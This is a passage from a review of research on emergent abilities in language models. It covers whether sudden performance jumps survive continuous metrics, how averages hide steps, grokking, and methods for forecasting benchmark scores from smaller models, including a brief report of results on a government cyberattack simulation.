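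For the NeurIPS version of the paper, Schaeffer and colleagues changed the key phrase to "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities". In both versions they deny "claiming that large language models cannot display emergent abilities". In the published version they add that the best metric arguably depends on what people want from a model, and that they know of no research on whether human judgement has a threshold. They also allow that some abilities may look sudden only because of the metric, while others appear abruptly because the scaling law has a break.

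## Jumps that remain under continuous measures, and averages that hide them

Schaeffer and colleagues allowed that some abilities may appear abruptly for reasons other than the metric. Several groups have since found sharp rises that remain under continuous measures. Others have shown that a smooth curve can be the sum of many sudden changes, so smoothness alone does not rule out jumps.

### A threshold in the training loss

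A small model trained on a lot of text can reach the same loss as a larger model trained on less. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) therefore plotted performance against training loss instead of model size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese. They saved a checkpoint (a copy of the model at that moment) about every 43 billion tokens and tested the checkpoints on 12 benchmarks.

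On each benchmark, the results for all three models fell on roughly the same curve. Eight of the curves rose from the start. The other four stayed at chance level until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then climbed gradually, which is evidence of a kink rather than a jump. Those four were for MMLU (four-option exam questions), C-Eval (a Chinese equivalent), GSM8K (mathematical word problems) and a Chinese translation of GSM8K.

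The point at which scores began to climb depended on the amount of training as well as model size. Du and colleagues also trained 28 models with 0.3 to 6 billion parameters on at most 500 billion tokens, which stayed close to chance on the same four benchmarks. Models with 1.5 and 6 billion parameters improved on these benchmarks only when trained for much longer.

"Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective" rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures to check whether right-or-wrong scoring had caused the threshold. Like accuracy, the probability of the correct option began to rise at a pretraining loss of about 2.2. The Brier score, where lower is better, began to improve earlier, but before that point it fell only to 0.75, the score for giving each of four options equal probability. A model can get that far just by becoming less overconfident.

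Du and colleagues make the same argument about the LaMDA tasks on which the Brier score had seemed to remove emergence. One small model's score would be implausibly low unless Schaeffer and his co-authors had divided each score by the number of options, so Du and colleagues suspect that they did. Guessing would then score 0.25 with two options, 0.19 with four and 0.16 with five, and only the largest LaMDA model would beat it. If Du and colleagues are right, the smooth curves show smaller models approaching the score for guessing, which is weak evidence that those models had the ability.

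### Whether the loss axis could create the bend

Putting loss on the horizontal axis does distort the curve. If the loss follows L = E + (N₀/N)^α, where E is the lowest possible loss, then

dL/d(ln N) = −α(L − E).

The loss therefore falls more slowly as it approaches E. A score that rises steadily with the logarithm of model size will look increasingly steep when plotted against the loss, with a slope proportional to 1/(L − E). If E were 1.7, the slope would triple as the loss fell from 2.6 to 2.0.

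This distortion cannot produce a flat stretch, though. In the same example, the score would make more than half its total gain before the loss reached 2.2. The researchers also used the same axis to plot the eight benchmarks that improved from the start. If the axis had caused the bend, it should have appeared in all twelve curves.

The apparent kink could still be the start of a steep, smooth rise. On MMLU, which has about 14,000 questions, a model that knew 1% of the answers would be hard to distinguish from one that guessed them all. On C-Eval, which has about 1,300, the same would be true of a model that knew 3%. The continuous measures also covered only MMLU and C-Eval, so all-or-nothing scoring could explain the flat stretches on the two sets of word problems.

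It is also unclear what the models gained at the threshold. They may have learned how to answer multiple-choice questions in the required format rather than the knowledge that the questions test. But RACE, a reading test with a similar format, improved from the start, which counts against this explanation. Du and colleagues suggest instead that the four benchmarks are harder. The threshold of 2.2 has no general meaning, since the loss depends on the training text and how developers divide it into tokens.

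### A sharp rise within one training run

Researchers can also use checkpoints to look for jumps during training. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied five sizes of the openly available Pythia models, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds for each size. Each run lasts 143,000 training steps, and the checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, except for some early ones.

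In one test, a model saw a string of text followed by the same string without its last token, and had to predict that token. The probability of the correct token stayed very small for much of training, then rose sharply between two consecutive checkpoints. The timing of this jump varied by seed. All ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million learned the task, but some smaller ones never did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average.

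This probability is a continuous measure, but it can still hide early progress, because even a large fall in the loss barely changes a probability close to zero. A chart of the loss on the same token would show whether there was any early progress. Intermediate checkpoints might also reveal a gradual rise, since 1,000 steps of Pythia's training cover about 2 billion tokens.

The stronger evidence comes from an intervention on the models' attention heads, the transformer components that determine how much each token draws on each earlier one. Baherwani and colleagues recorded every head's attention pattern just after the rise. They then ran the preceding checkpoint on the same text, replacing one head's pattern at a time with the later version, and measured how much the probability of the correct token increased. Replacing the patterns of the 16 most influential heads together recovered most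 of the later model's advantage.

The rest of the earlier model was unchanged, so it could already use the right attention patterns but had not learned to produce them. Some improvement was to be expected, because the researchers chose the 16 heads for their effect on the same text. The method also cannot predict when a model will learn a task, because it needs patterns from a model that has already learned it.

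The result was clearer on an artificial task, in which a small transformer had to produce 16 binary digits, each of which depended on whether the sum of three particular input digits was odd or even. The loss stayed level for long periods and then dropped sharply, each drop coming when the model learned which inputs mattered for one of the outputs. When the researchers biased every attention head towards the correct inputs, the model learned the task smoothly and almost at once. The search for the right inputs therefore seems to cause the plateaus.

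The Pythia tests covered only simple skills in models with fewer than a billion parameters, and each charted results for a single piece of text. The rise came at different times for different texts, even within one task, so an average over many texts would have risen more smoothly.

### Two peaks across training seeds

If some training runs learn a skill and others do not, a chart's shape can depend on which run it shows. Zhao, Qin and colleagues, in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained 200 small transformers of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs formed two clusters, one at low accuracy and one at high. As size increased, the most common accuracy jumped from low to high, while the average rose more smoothly.

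The following example shows how this can happen. Suppose every successful run scores 90% and every failed run scores 0%:

| Model size | Share of runs that succeed | Most common score | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0% | 18% |
| 2 | 40% | 0% | 36% |
| 3 | 60% | 90% | 54% |
| 4 | 80% | 90% | 72% |

The average rises by 18 points at every step, although no model scores near 36% or 54%. A researcher who trained only one model of each size would have a 54% chance of seeing a single clean jump, after size 1, 2 or 3, and a 39% chance of seeing a larger model fail where a smaller one had succeeded.

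Two peaks in the distribution of scores across seeds suggest a real step. If a skill grew gradually with model size and the seed added only a little random variation, some sizes should produce mostly half-skilled models. When the models instead split into two groups with few in between, each model probably either learned a working method or didn't.

A scoring transform can also create two peaks. Suppose the log-odds of success across runs follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 3. This curve has one peak, but 23% of the runs have a success rate below 10%, another 23% have a rate above 90%, and only 5% have a rate between 45% and 55%. Exact match on 40-digit sums could easily have this effect.

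Zhao and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer, and the two clusters remained. These clusters are better evidence than the ones in accuracy, because the loss has no upper limit at which poor runs could pile up.

They found a similar split on MMLU, using a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters. Training a language model from scratch many times would have been too expensive, so they reset the model's last attention layer and output layer with 80 different seeds. They then trained each version further on news text and MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 10% of this text, one cluster of models scored near 0% and the other scored 25% or more. A statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the distribution of losses had a single peak (p < 0.001). The models near 0% had failed to learn the answer format, so much of this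 jump comes from learning to give a valid answer rather than knowing the right one.

A test of English grammar shows more clearly why there may be no intermediate results. Small models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted two different rules. The rules gave different answers on the test sentences, so a model that consistently followed the correct rule scored 100% and one that consistently followed the other scored 0%. Most of the six-layer models scored 100% and some scored 0%, while the three-layer models clustered around 70% and applied neither rule consistently.

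The clusters sometimes appear abruptly. In the addition task, highly successful runs first appeared when the models reached three layers, or two attention heads per layer. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as the minimum capacity for learning the method. Layers and heads come in whole numbers, so no one can train a model in between to check for a gradual stage. Most runs did not succeed until the models were larger, so a researcher who trained only one model per size could badly overestimate the minimum.

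### How sudden steps add up to a smooth loss

Averaging over skills can hide steps, just as averaging over seeds can. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that this is why the overall loss falls smoothly. In their model, a network's knowledge consists of separate skills, or quanta, each of which the network either has or lacks. It learns the most frequently used skills first.

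Suppose that each piece of text requires exactly one skill, and that the k-th most common skill is needed with probability

p_k = k^(−(α+1)) / ζ(α+1),

where α is positive and ζ(α+1) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The loss on text that needs a given skill is b before the network learns it and a afterwards. Once the network has learned the first n skills, its average loss is

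L_n = a·(p₁ + … + p_n) + b·(p_{n+1} + p_{n+2} + …)

= a + (b − a)·(p_{n+1} + p_{n+2} + …).

The remaining sum is the share of text that needs a skill the network still lacks. Replacing the sum with an integral gives

L_n ≈ a + (b − a)·n^(−α) / (α·ζ(α+1)).

The loss above a is therefore a power law in the number of skills. If every skill takes the same number of parameters, n is proportional to model size N, and the loss above a falls as N^(−α). If a network instead needs a fixed number of examples to learn each skill, then by the same reasoning the loss above a follows a power law in the amount of training data, with exponent α/(α+1).

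The individual steps don't show in the overall loss because each is a small part of it. Learning the n-th skill removes about α/n of the loss that remains above a. If α is 0.4, that is 4% for the 10th skill, 0.4% for the 100th and 0.04% for the 1,000th. But on a test that needs only the 1,000th skill, learning it cuts the loss from b to a, so performance on that test can jump while the overall loss looks smooth.

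In this model, a benchmark score rises steeply if the skills the benchmark needs are close together in the order of learning, and gradually if they are far apart. Michaud and colleagues suggest that developers could forecast an ability by estimating how often the relevant skill is useful in the training text, but do not test this.

They did test the mechanism on 500 artificial subtasks. In each, a network had to tell whether the sum of three particular digits out of 100 was odd or even. They set the subtasks' frequencies to follow the formula with α = 0.4. As they increased the training data or the width of the network, the average loss followed a power law, while the loss on individual subtasks dropped abruptly, roughly in order of frequency.

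The evidence from real text is much weaker. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of seven Pythia models on about 10 million tokens. On some tokens the loss fell suddenly at one model size, but on most it improved at several sizes. The theory can explain these results only if most predictions use several skills. The distribution of losses on individual tokens also lacks the two peaks it would have in the simple version of the theory, where every token has a loss of either a or b.

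Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns comes in discrete pieces. They grant that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation, and that some of the sudden drops could be noise, because they had only one run of each size. A power law in the average loss is therefore compatible with sudden learning, gradual learning or a mixture of the two.

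### The same problem in animal learning

Psychologists encountered the problem of averages hiding jumps long before language models existed. Suppose 20 animals each jump from 50% to 95% correct in a single session, with one animal jumping per session over 20 sessions. The group average then rises steadily by 2.25 points per session, although no animal learned gradually.

*Slow or sudden*, a review of learning curves in neuroscience, traces warnings about group averages back to the 1930s and argues that averaging obscures how quickly many animals go from novice to expert. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* cites a later warning by the psychologist William Estes that infinitely many sets of individual curves could produce the same average curve. The paper applies this warning to tasks in which people discover a rule suddenly but at different times, so the average at any point mixes people who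 have found the rule with people who have not.

A moving average can also hide a jump that everyone makes at the same time. In *Improving Accuracy and Temporal Resolution of Learning Curve Estimation*, a conventional moving average of data from 20 subjects gave a smooth S-shaped curve that masked the effects of breaks between training sessions, because the averaging window ran across the breaks.

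Some individuals do learn gradually, though. *Behavioral Repertoire Influences the Rate and Nature of Learning in Climbing*, a small study of people learning to climb, reports that movement became smoother gradually in four participants, suddenly in two or three, and not at all in one. A smooth group curve is a reason to look at individuals, but it does not show what shape their curves will have.

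One remedy is to line up the individual curves at the moment each learner succeeds before averaging them, but this can create a false jump. Suppose many people toss coins and an analyst lines up their results at the start of each person's first run of five heads. Those five tosses are all heads by definition, and any toss just before them must be tails, so the average jumps from 0% to 100% although nobody has learned anything. To avoid this, researchers who line up training runs at the moment a skill appears should choose that moment with one set of questions and measure the rise with another.

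### Changes that cancel within the loss

Splitting the loss into individual tokens may still not reveal every sudden change. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) splits each token's loss further, using a method called POLCA. Training moves a model's parameters in many directions at once, and POLCA estimates how much the movement along each chosen direction changes the loss on each token. Suppose movement in one direction lowers a token's loss by 0.30 nats while movement in another raises it by 0.25. The token's total loss falls by only 0.05 nats, so neither larger change is visible in it.

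They then grouped tokens whose losses changed in similar ways along the same direction. For one group, "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence, the loss along one direction dropped suddenly. The losses of two other groups moved in opposite ways. One group contained noun phrases that rename the noun before them, and the other contained similar-looking phrases with a different role, such as items in a list. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss revealed no sudden drops except very early in training.

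The groups match recognisable points of grammar, which suggests that they are more than noise. But a search over many directions and groups will find some sudden changes by chance, and it would be useful to know how many recur in runs with other seeds. A sudden change along one direction also need not produce a sudden change in behaviour, because the model's output depends on all its parameters.

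*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* also reports a transition that the loss curve does not show, in a 3.6-million-parameter character-level model trained on Shakespeare. Part of the evidence is a sudden change in the number of correctly spelled words. But a word is correct only if every character is right, so this count could rise steeply for the same reason exact-match scores can.

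### Grokking

Some small networks learn almost a whole task at once, so the jump is visible even in the average. The best-known case is grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early but answers new ones at about chance level until, after much more training, it suddenly gets nearly all of them right. Researchers first described it in networks that learned modular arithmetic, where the answer is the remainder after division by a fixed number. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 9 + 5 is 2.

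Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a small transformer does this kind of addition. It treats each number as an angle on a circle, so that adding two numbers amounts to adding two rotations. If a and b are the numbers and w is a fixed frequency, the network can combine them with the identity

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb).

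The trained network relies on a small set of key frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues used to define two measures of internal progress. The restricted loss measures how well the network performs with only these frequencies, and the excluded loss measures how well it performs without them. Both changed continuously before the sudden improvement on new examples. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes their account of grokking as three phases of learning, each with continuous progress on some measure.

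A mechanism that strengthens gradually can still improve the answers abruptly. The network gives whichever answer has the highest score, so the rotation mechanism changes an answer only once it outweighs everything else that affects the scores. Every sum uses the same mechanism, so many answers probably change from wrong to right at about the same time. Accuracy on a benchmark that drew on many different mechanisms would improve more gradually.

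Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, studied the odd-or-even problem, known as sparse parity, on its own. The network sees n binary digits and must determine whether k particular digits have an odd sum, without being told which digits count. Someone who knows all but one of the relevant digits can only guess, because the missing digit is equally likely to make the sum odd or even. If 3 of 100 digits are relevant, they could be any of 161,700 combinations.

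Barak and colleagues show mathematically that each training step on this task slightly strengthens the network's response to the relevant digits, and that these small gains accumulate. A network that tried combinations at random would instead make no progress until it happened on the right one. Neither the error rate nor the loss reveals these accumulating gains, so replacing right-or-wrong scoring with the loss would not make the curve gradual.

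### When behaviour jumps and the mechanism does not

Whether such a jump is real depends on which quantity the claim is about. In sparse parity, the network's performance jumps by any ordinary measure of its output, while its internal response to the relevant digits grows steadily. For a user, the network quickly goes from useless to reliable. The gradual change in the weights describes the mechanism and doesn't make the jump in behaviour a mirage.

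Sparse parity closely resembles the scoring artefacts, since in both cases a steady quantity passes through a nonlinear function. But the nonlinearity in sparse parity comes from the task and the network, so researchers cannot remove it by choosing a different scoring rule, as they can with the artefacts.

Some internal changes may be abrupt too. In the Pythia models, the attention patterns changed between the same two checkpoints as the behaviour. The patterns may have been building up in a form the researchers did not measure, as the response to the relevant digits does in sparse parity. A claim that a mechanism changed suddenly therefore also depends on the measure and on the spacing of the checkpoints.

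For safety testing, a gradual mechanism is useful only if testers can measure it before the behaviour appears. An observer of a sparse parity network who didn't know which digits were relevant would have only its 50% accuracy as evidence. Nanda and colleagues likewise had to understand the finished network before they could define the restricted and excluded losses. A fairer test of such measures would be to fix them in advance and use them to predict when a new run, with a different seed or a related task, will suddenly improve.

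## Predicting all-or-nothing scores from smoother measures

A measure that improves steadily in small models is most useful if researchers can use it to forecast the score people care about. Several groups have tried to forecast exact match and multiple-choice accuracy from such measures, and have succeeded on some tasks over limited ranges of scale.

### When only complete success counts

Wei accepts that some tasks improve smoothly under a softer measure, but argues that exact match is often the score people want. Someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38. The answer 37 is closer than −2.591, but partial credit for it would not help test whether the model can add, and any rule for awarding it would be arbitrary. He thinks a benchmark should reward the behaviour researchers want, because they optimise whatever it rewards.

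The argument is strongest when partial success is worth nothing. A program with one wrong character may not run, and a proof with one false step is invalid. In such cases, the scoring transform describes how the outcome depends on the model's reliability. If reliability per step improves steadily, the share of long jobs that a model finishes still rises steeply. The steep rise would be an artefact if read as a measure of reliability, but the model's usefulness does rise that steeply.

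Few outcomes are completely all-or-nothing, though. A program with one wrong character, for example, is nearly as useful as a correct one if a person can fix it. Whether exact match is the right score therefore depends on who will use the answer and how.

### A test with 32 steps

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated attack on a corporate network that takes 32 steps. It estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, was the first to complete all the steps. The Decoder, a technology news site, gives the average for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* lists the completions reported in May:

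| Model | Average steps completed (April tests) | Full completions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 of 32 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | 22 of 32 | 3 of 10 attempts |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 3 of 10 attempts |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | – | 6 of 10 attempts |

Between the first two models, the average rose by 38% while complete runs went from none to three in ten. If the earlier Mythos version averaged exactly 22 steps, its three complete runs account for 96 of its 220 steps, and its other seven averaged about 18. Most of the gain in the average therefore came from the complete runs, since the unfinished ones got only slightly further than Opus 4.6 did.

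The average number of steps completed gives earlier warning than the completion rate, since a model that gets halfway is closer to finishing than one that fails at the start. But it doesn't show how close the model is. An average of 16 steps could mean that a model finishes half its runs and fails the rest immediately, or that it always stops halfway. If every step were equally likely to succeed and each run ended at the first failure, averages of 16 and 22 would imply completion rates of about 21% and 46%. The actual rates were lower, which would be expected if later steps were harder, but there were too few attempts to be sure.

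They also leave some doubt about the gap between the two Mythos versions. If the versions were equally good, chance alone would put them at least three completions apart about a quarter of the time. The gap is probably real, though. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* describes the version Anthropic released to partners as much stronger than an early internal one, and The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* attributes the six completions to the partner version. Even a complete run does not show that a model would succeed against a real company, because the simulated network had no active defences, as The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* notes.

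### Forecasting in two stages

Wei says that a smooth measure would be very significant if it could predict a more important score that jumps, but that he had seen no substantial evidence of this for exact match or multiple choice. He suggests testing this by using small models to predict a large model's loss and then converting that loss into a score.

Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, use a standard version of this two-stage forecast. The first stage predicts the loss L from the training compute C:

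L(C) = A/C^α + E.

The second stage converts the loss into accuracy with an S-shaped curve:

accuracy(L) = a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b.

Here b is the score from guessing, a is how far the curve rises above b, L₀ is the loss at the middle of the rise, and k sets the steepness. If a is positive, k is negative, because accuracy goes up as the loss goes down. Researchers estimate all four from small models and their checkpoints.

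If every small model scores at the guessing floor, we can estimate b from their scores but learn almost nothing about L₀ or k. Suppose that three small models have losses of 3.0, 2.8 and 2.6 on a test with four options. Two curves with a = 75%, b = 25% and k = −10, but with midpoints (L₀) of 2.0 and 1.8, predict scores for these models that are within 0.2 percentage points of each other. For a larger model with a loss of 2.0, the first curve predicts 62.5% and the second 34%, and even a perfect forecast of that loss would not show which is right.

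The second stage can also magnify errors from the first. In the middle of either curve, predicting a loss 0.05 nats too low raises the forecast accuracy by about 9 points, while on the floor the same error has almost no effect.

### Probability on the wrong answers

Schaeffer and colleagues found in 2024 that the loss on the right option is not enough to predict accuracy on multiple-choice tests, because accuracy also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options.

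Consider one question with three options. A small model gives the right option a probability of 10% and the wrong ones 6% and 4%. The remaining 80% goes to text that isn't one of the options. A larger model gives the right option 36% and the wrong ones 45% and 9%. The measures disagree about whether the larger model is better:

| Measure | Small model | Larger model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the right option | −2.30 | −1.02 | Better |
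| Probability of the right option | 10% | 36% | Better |
| Right option's share of the three | 50% | 40% | Worse |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.38 | 0.62 | Worse |
| Right-or-wrong mark | 1 | 0 | Worse |

If this happened on ten of a hundred questions and nothing else changed, the average probability of the right answer would rise by 2.6 percentage points while accuracy fell by 10.

The third row is the first to lose information. A share of 50% could come from 10% out of 20% or from 40% out of 80%, so the share alone doesn't determine the probability forecast in the first stage. The Brier score also depends on how the wrong options divide the remaining share, while the all-or-nothing mark depends only on which option has the largest share.

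Schaeffer and colleagues found that the weakening correlations with training compute on the ARC Challenge test were typical. Across 12 benchmarks, the correlations weakened in the order of the table in 82% to 90% of the combinations of benchmark, model family and summary statistic, depending on the type of correlation. They also found that nearly any probability for the right option could occur with nearly any share.

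Even over many questions, a forecast of the average probability on wrong options cannot predict accuracy. Suppose a model gives the right option a 40% probability on every question of a three-option test. It gets every question right if the wrong options have 30% each, but every question wrong if they have 50% and 10%. The average probability on wrong options is 30% in both cases.

As compute increased, the probabilities of right and wrong options tended to rise together, perhaps because larger models treat more of the options as plausible text. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability of each wrong option on each question separately. They leave open whether this would work, because the probability of the wrong options varied by several orders of magnitude for a given probability of the right one.

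Accuracy can fall as models grow, which researchers call inverse scaling. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this may happen when a wrong option is the more probable continuation of the text, because larger models are more confident and choose it consistently. One such task, hindsight neglect, asks whether a bet was worth taking, given the odds. In the worked examples, every good bet wins and every bad bet loses. The model then has to judge a bet whose outcome went against the odds. Larger models did worse on this task until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

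A standard two-stage forecast cannot reproduce such a reversal. If the loss keeps falling and accuracy always rises as it falls, the predicted score can only go up. Wei gives a reversal of this kind as an example of emergence, and doubts that any change of metric would make it predictable. Rescaling the scores with an increasing transform could not, because it preserves their order, but a different readout might.

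### Predicting GPT-4's success at programming

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an early success in using smaller models to predict GPT-4's performance on the programming test HumanEval before GPT-4 finished training. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It then fitted a power law to the mean log pass rate, which is the average over problems of the logarithm of the success rate. The report shows the result for the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate.

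OpenAI could estimate the logarithms of the small models' success rates only because those models already solved these problems some of the time. PassUntil uses repeated sampling to extend such forecasts to rarer successes, but neither method works when the small models' true success rate is zero.

An accurate mean log pass rate also doesn't determine the ordinary score. If a model solves one problem 1% of the time and another every time, the mean log pass rate is −2.3 and the average success rate is 50.5%. If it solves each of them 10% of the time, the mean log pass rate is still −2.3 but the average success rate is 10%. Forecasting the score also requires knowing how success rates vary between problems.

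### Bringing the rise forward by fine-tuning

When every available model scores no better than guessing, researchers can give small models extra help and see how much they need. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) did this in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* by fine-tuning models, which means training them further on examples of one task. Fine-tuned models began to beat guessing at a higher pretraining loss (that is, when they were weaker) than models that saw only a few worked examples in the prompt. With more fine-tuning examples, even weaker models began to beat guessing.

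They described the rise with two straight lines that meet at an elbow:

score = A·max(E − L, 0) + B,

where L is the pretraining loss, B is the floor, A is the slope after the elbow and E is the loss at which the rise begins. (These letters are separate from the ones in the two-stage forecast.) The elbow moves with the number of fine-tuning examples, D, according to

E(D) = k·(log D)^α + C.

They fitted the curve to several values of D, then extrapolated down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. This gave them a forecast of when models will begin to improve without fine-tuning.

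The researchers tested the method on OpenLLaMA, a series of openly available models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They fitted the curve only to the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints, which scored close to guessing, and checked it against the larger ones. The four tasks were MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) and CoLA (whether a sentence is grammatical). All four predictions came within 0.1 nats of the true elbow.

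Snell and colleagues then removed the most advanced checkpoints to see how early they could make a successful forecast. The first model to beat guessing used 4.3 times as much training compute as the most advanced checkpoint in their earliest successful forecast for MMLU, 3.9 times for GSM8K, 2.3 times for CoLA and 1.9 times for CommonsenseQA. On GSM8K, one forecast narrowly failed, although forecasts using more and fewer checkpoints succeeded. They acknowledge that these leads are far shorter than the thousandfold lead OpenAI had shown for abilities that smaller models already have.

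They counted any forecast within 0.1 nats as a success, which is a fairly loose standard. On the scaling curve for Meta's Llama 2, a further 0.15 nats corresponded to growing from 70 to about 325 billion parameters, so an error of 0.1 nats could mean predicting a model two or three times too large or too small. That is not much less than the leads themselves. However, many of their errors were much smaller than 0.1 nats.

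Snell and colleagues made their most ambitious forecast for APPS, a hard programming test. The largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16% of the problems. Snell and colleagues predicted that improvement would begin at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. They could not check this without a larger model trained on the same data.

The method predicts when scores will begin to rise, but predicting how high they go would require a different formula. It also requires suitable examples for fine-tuning, which may be hard to find for a task that involves many skills. No one knows why fine-tuning moves the elbow. It might speed up the learning of a new ability, or it might bring out one that the model already had.

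### Choosing between training texts

Developers often need to know only which of two options will produce the better model, and that is easier to predict than a score. Magnusson and colleagues trained 1,050 models, one for each combination of 25 text collections, 14 model sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three random seeds. For every pair of collections, they checked whether small models could predict which collection would give the better billion-parameter model.

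Ranking the collections by the scores of 150-million-parameter models was right for about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Eight ways of fitting curves to several sizes, including the two-stage forecast, did no better for the same compute. Unlike a ranking at a single size, curve fitting can predict that one collection will overtake another as models grow, but errors in the fitted curves may have outweighed that advantage.

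Smoother measures helped in some cases. On two programming tests, HumanEval and MBPP, small models' accuracy was almost useless for choosing between collections of training data. Ranking the collections by the probability that small models gave to the correct answer raised the share of right decisions to about 80%, even though the researchers still judged the large models by accuracy.

The same substitution did not work on two mathematics tests, where decisions stayed about as accurate as guessing. When the researchers judged the large models by probability as well, more than 80% of decisions were right. On these tests, the smooth measure therefore predicted its own value in large models but not their scores. A forecaster needs to check whether a smooth measure predicts the score before relying on it.

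On the multiple-choice tests, the most useful measure depended on how close the small models were to the target size. For most small models, the probability of the right option and the total probability of all the options each predicted decisions at least as well as any other measure. Close to the target size, accuracy and the measures that penalise probability on wrong options tended to predict better. Familiarity with a subject may be enough to separate collections at small sizes, while differences closer to the target size depend more on telling the right option from the wrong ones.

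### How often the curves hold

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, examined how often scores follow a predictable curve. They took results for 46 tasks from earlier work by Samir Gadre and colleagues and checked whether each task's scores lay close to a straight line when plotted against a simple transform of the loss. Only 18 tasks (39%) passed. On the other 28, scores fell with scale, changed direction, fluctuated too much, showed no trend or rose suddenly.

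The text used to measure loss could also change the result. To compare models trained on different collections, researchers need to measure their losses on the same text. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, models trained on two web collections, C4 and RedPajama, followed the same curve when the researchers measured loss on C4. When they measured it on code in 100 programming languages, the models trained on C4 seemed to score much better at the same loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, changing the text reversed which collection looked better.

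Small differences in set-up affected the 39% figure, so it is not a general success rate for forecasts. CommonsenseQA gave an irregular curve for Gadre's models and a clean one for the DataDecide models, and Gadre's version had fewer answer options. BoolQ, a test with yes-or-no questions, showed no trend for the DataDecide models, but only because their losses covered too narrow a range. Schaeffer and colleagues note that Gadre and colleagues also claim trends are clearer in averages over dozens of benchmarks. Averages help forecast general performance, but they help less with warnings about a particular ability.

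Some forecasts may fail because the small models behind them were poorly trained. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, varied how many combinations of training settings, such as the learning rate, they tried at each model size. With 4 combinations per size, the power law for the loss was invisible. With 64 it was visible but imprecise, and it gave accurate forecasts only with 256. Small models were particularly sensitive to these settings. About 8% of combinations came close to the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28% at 134 million.

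Better tuning would reduce errors in the first stage of a two-stage forecast, which carry over into the second. But forecasters could not use it to predict the loss at which a score will start to rise from its minimum, or how a model will divide probability among the wrong options.

### Following an expert's solution

A model that cannot solve a problem may still assign high probability to good steps towards a solution. Patel and colleagues use this idea in their 2026 work on proxy metrics, which take little compute and stand in for a benchmark score. They give a model a solution written by an expert (a person or a stronger model) and record its probabilities for each successive token, so the model does not need to produce its own answer.

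They use these probabilities to calculate ten basic measures, such as how often the expert's token is among the model's top five choices. They combine each measure with eight ways of weighting the tokens, such as giving more weight to rare ones, which makes 80 proxy metrics. An ordinary loss on web text weights every token equally and may capture little that is relevant to the task.

Across 18 models and six hard reasoning benchmarks, a combination of the metrics had an average rank correlation of 0.81 with the true scores, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. The loss on web text had a correlation of 0.36. The best single metric reached 0.54, and no single metric was best for everything. The researchers learned how to combine the metrics on four benchmarks at a time and tested the result on the other two.

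They also predicted how accuracy would change during one training run of OLMo-3-7B, an openly available model with 7 billion parameters. They fitted curves to checkpoints from the first 80,000 steps and predicted the scores after 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as far into training. Over ten multiple-choice benchmarks, the average error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from the loss and 5.5 for forecasts from compute. The average conceals large differences between benchmarks, as these four show:

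| Benchmark | Error using proxy metric | Error using loss | Error using compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.3 points | 9.4 points | 10.5 points |
| MMLU | 0.1 points | 3.6 points | 5.8 points |
| ARC Easy | 4.9 points | 0.1 points | 3.6 points |
| OpenBookQA | 6.9 points | 8.6 points | 0.0 points |

The proxy metrics gave the best forecast on five of the ten benchmarks, and either loss or compute gave the best forecast on the other five. Patel and colleagues call their method comparable even on the benchmarks where it lost, but this is hard to accept for ARC Easy and OpenBookQA. The method's main advantage was that its largest error was 6.9 points, while the other two methods each had errors above 10 points.

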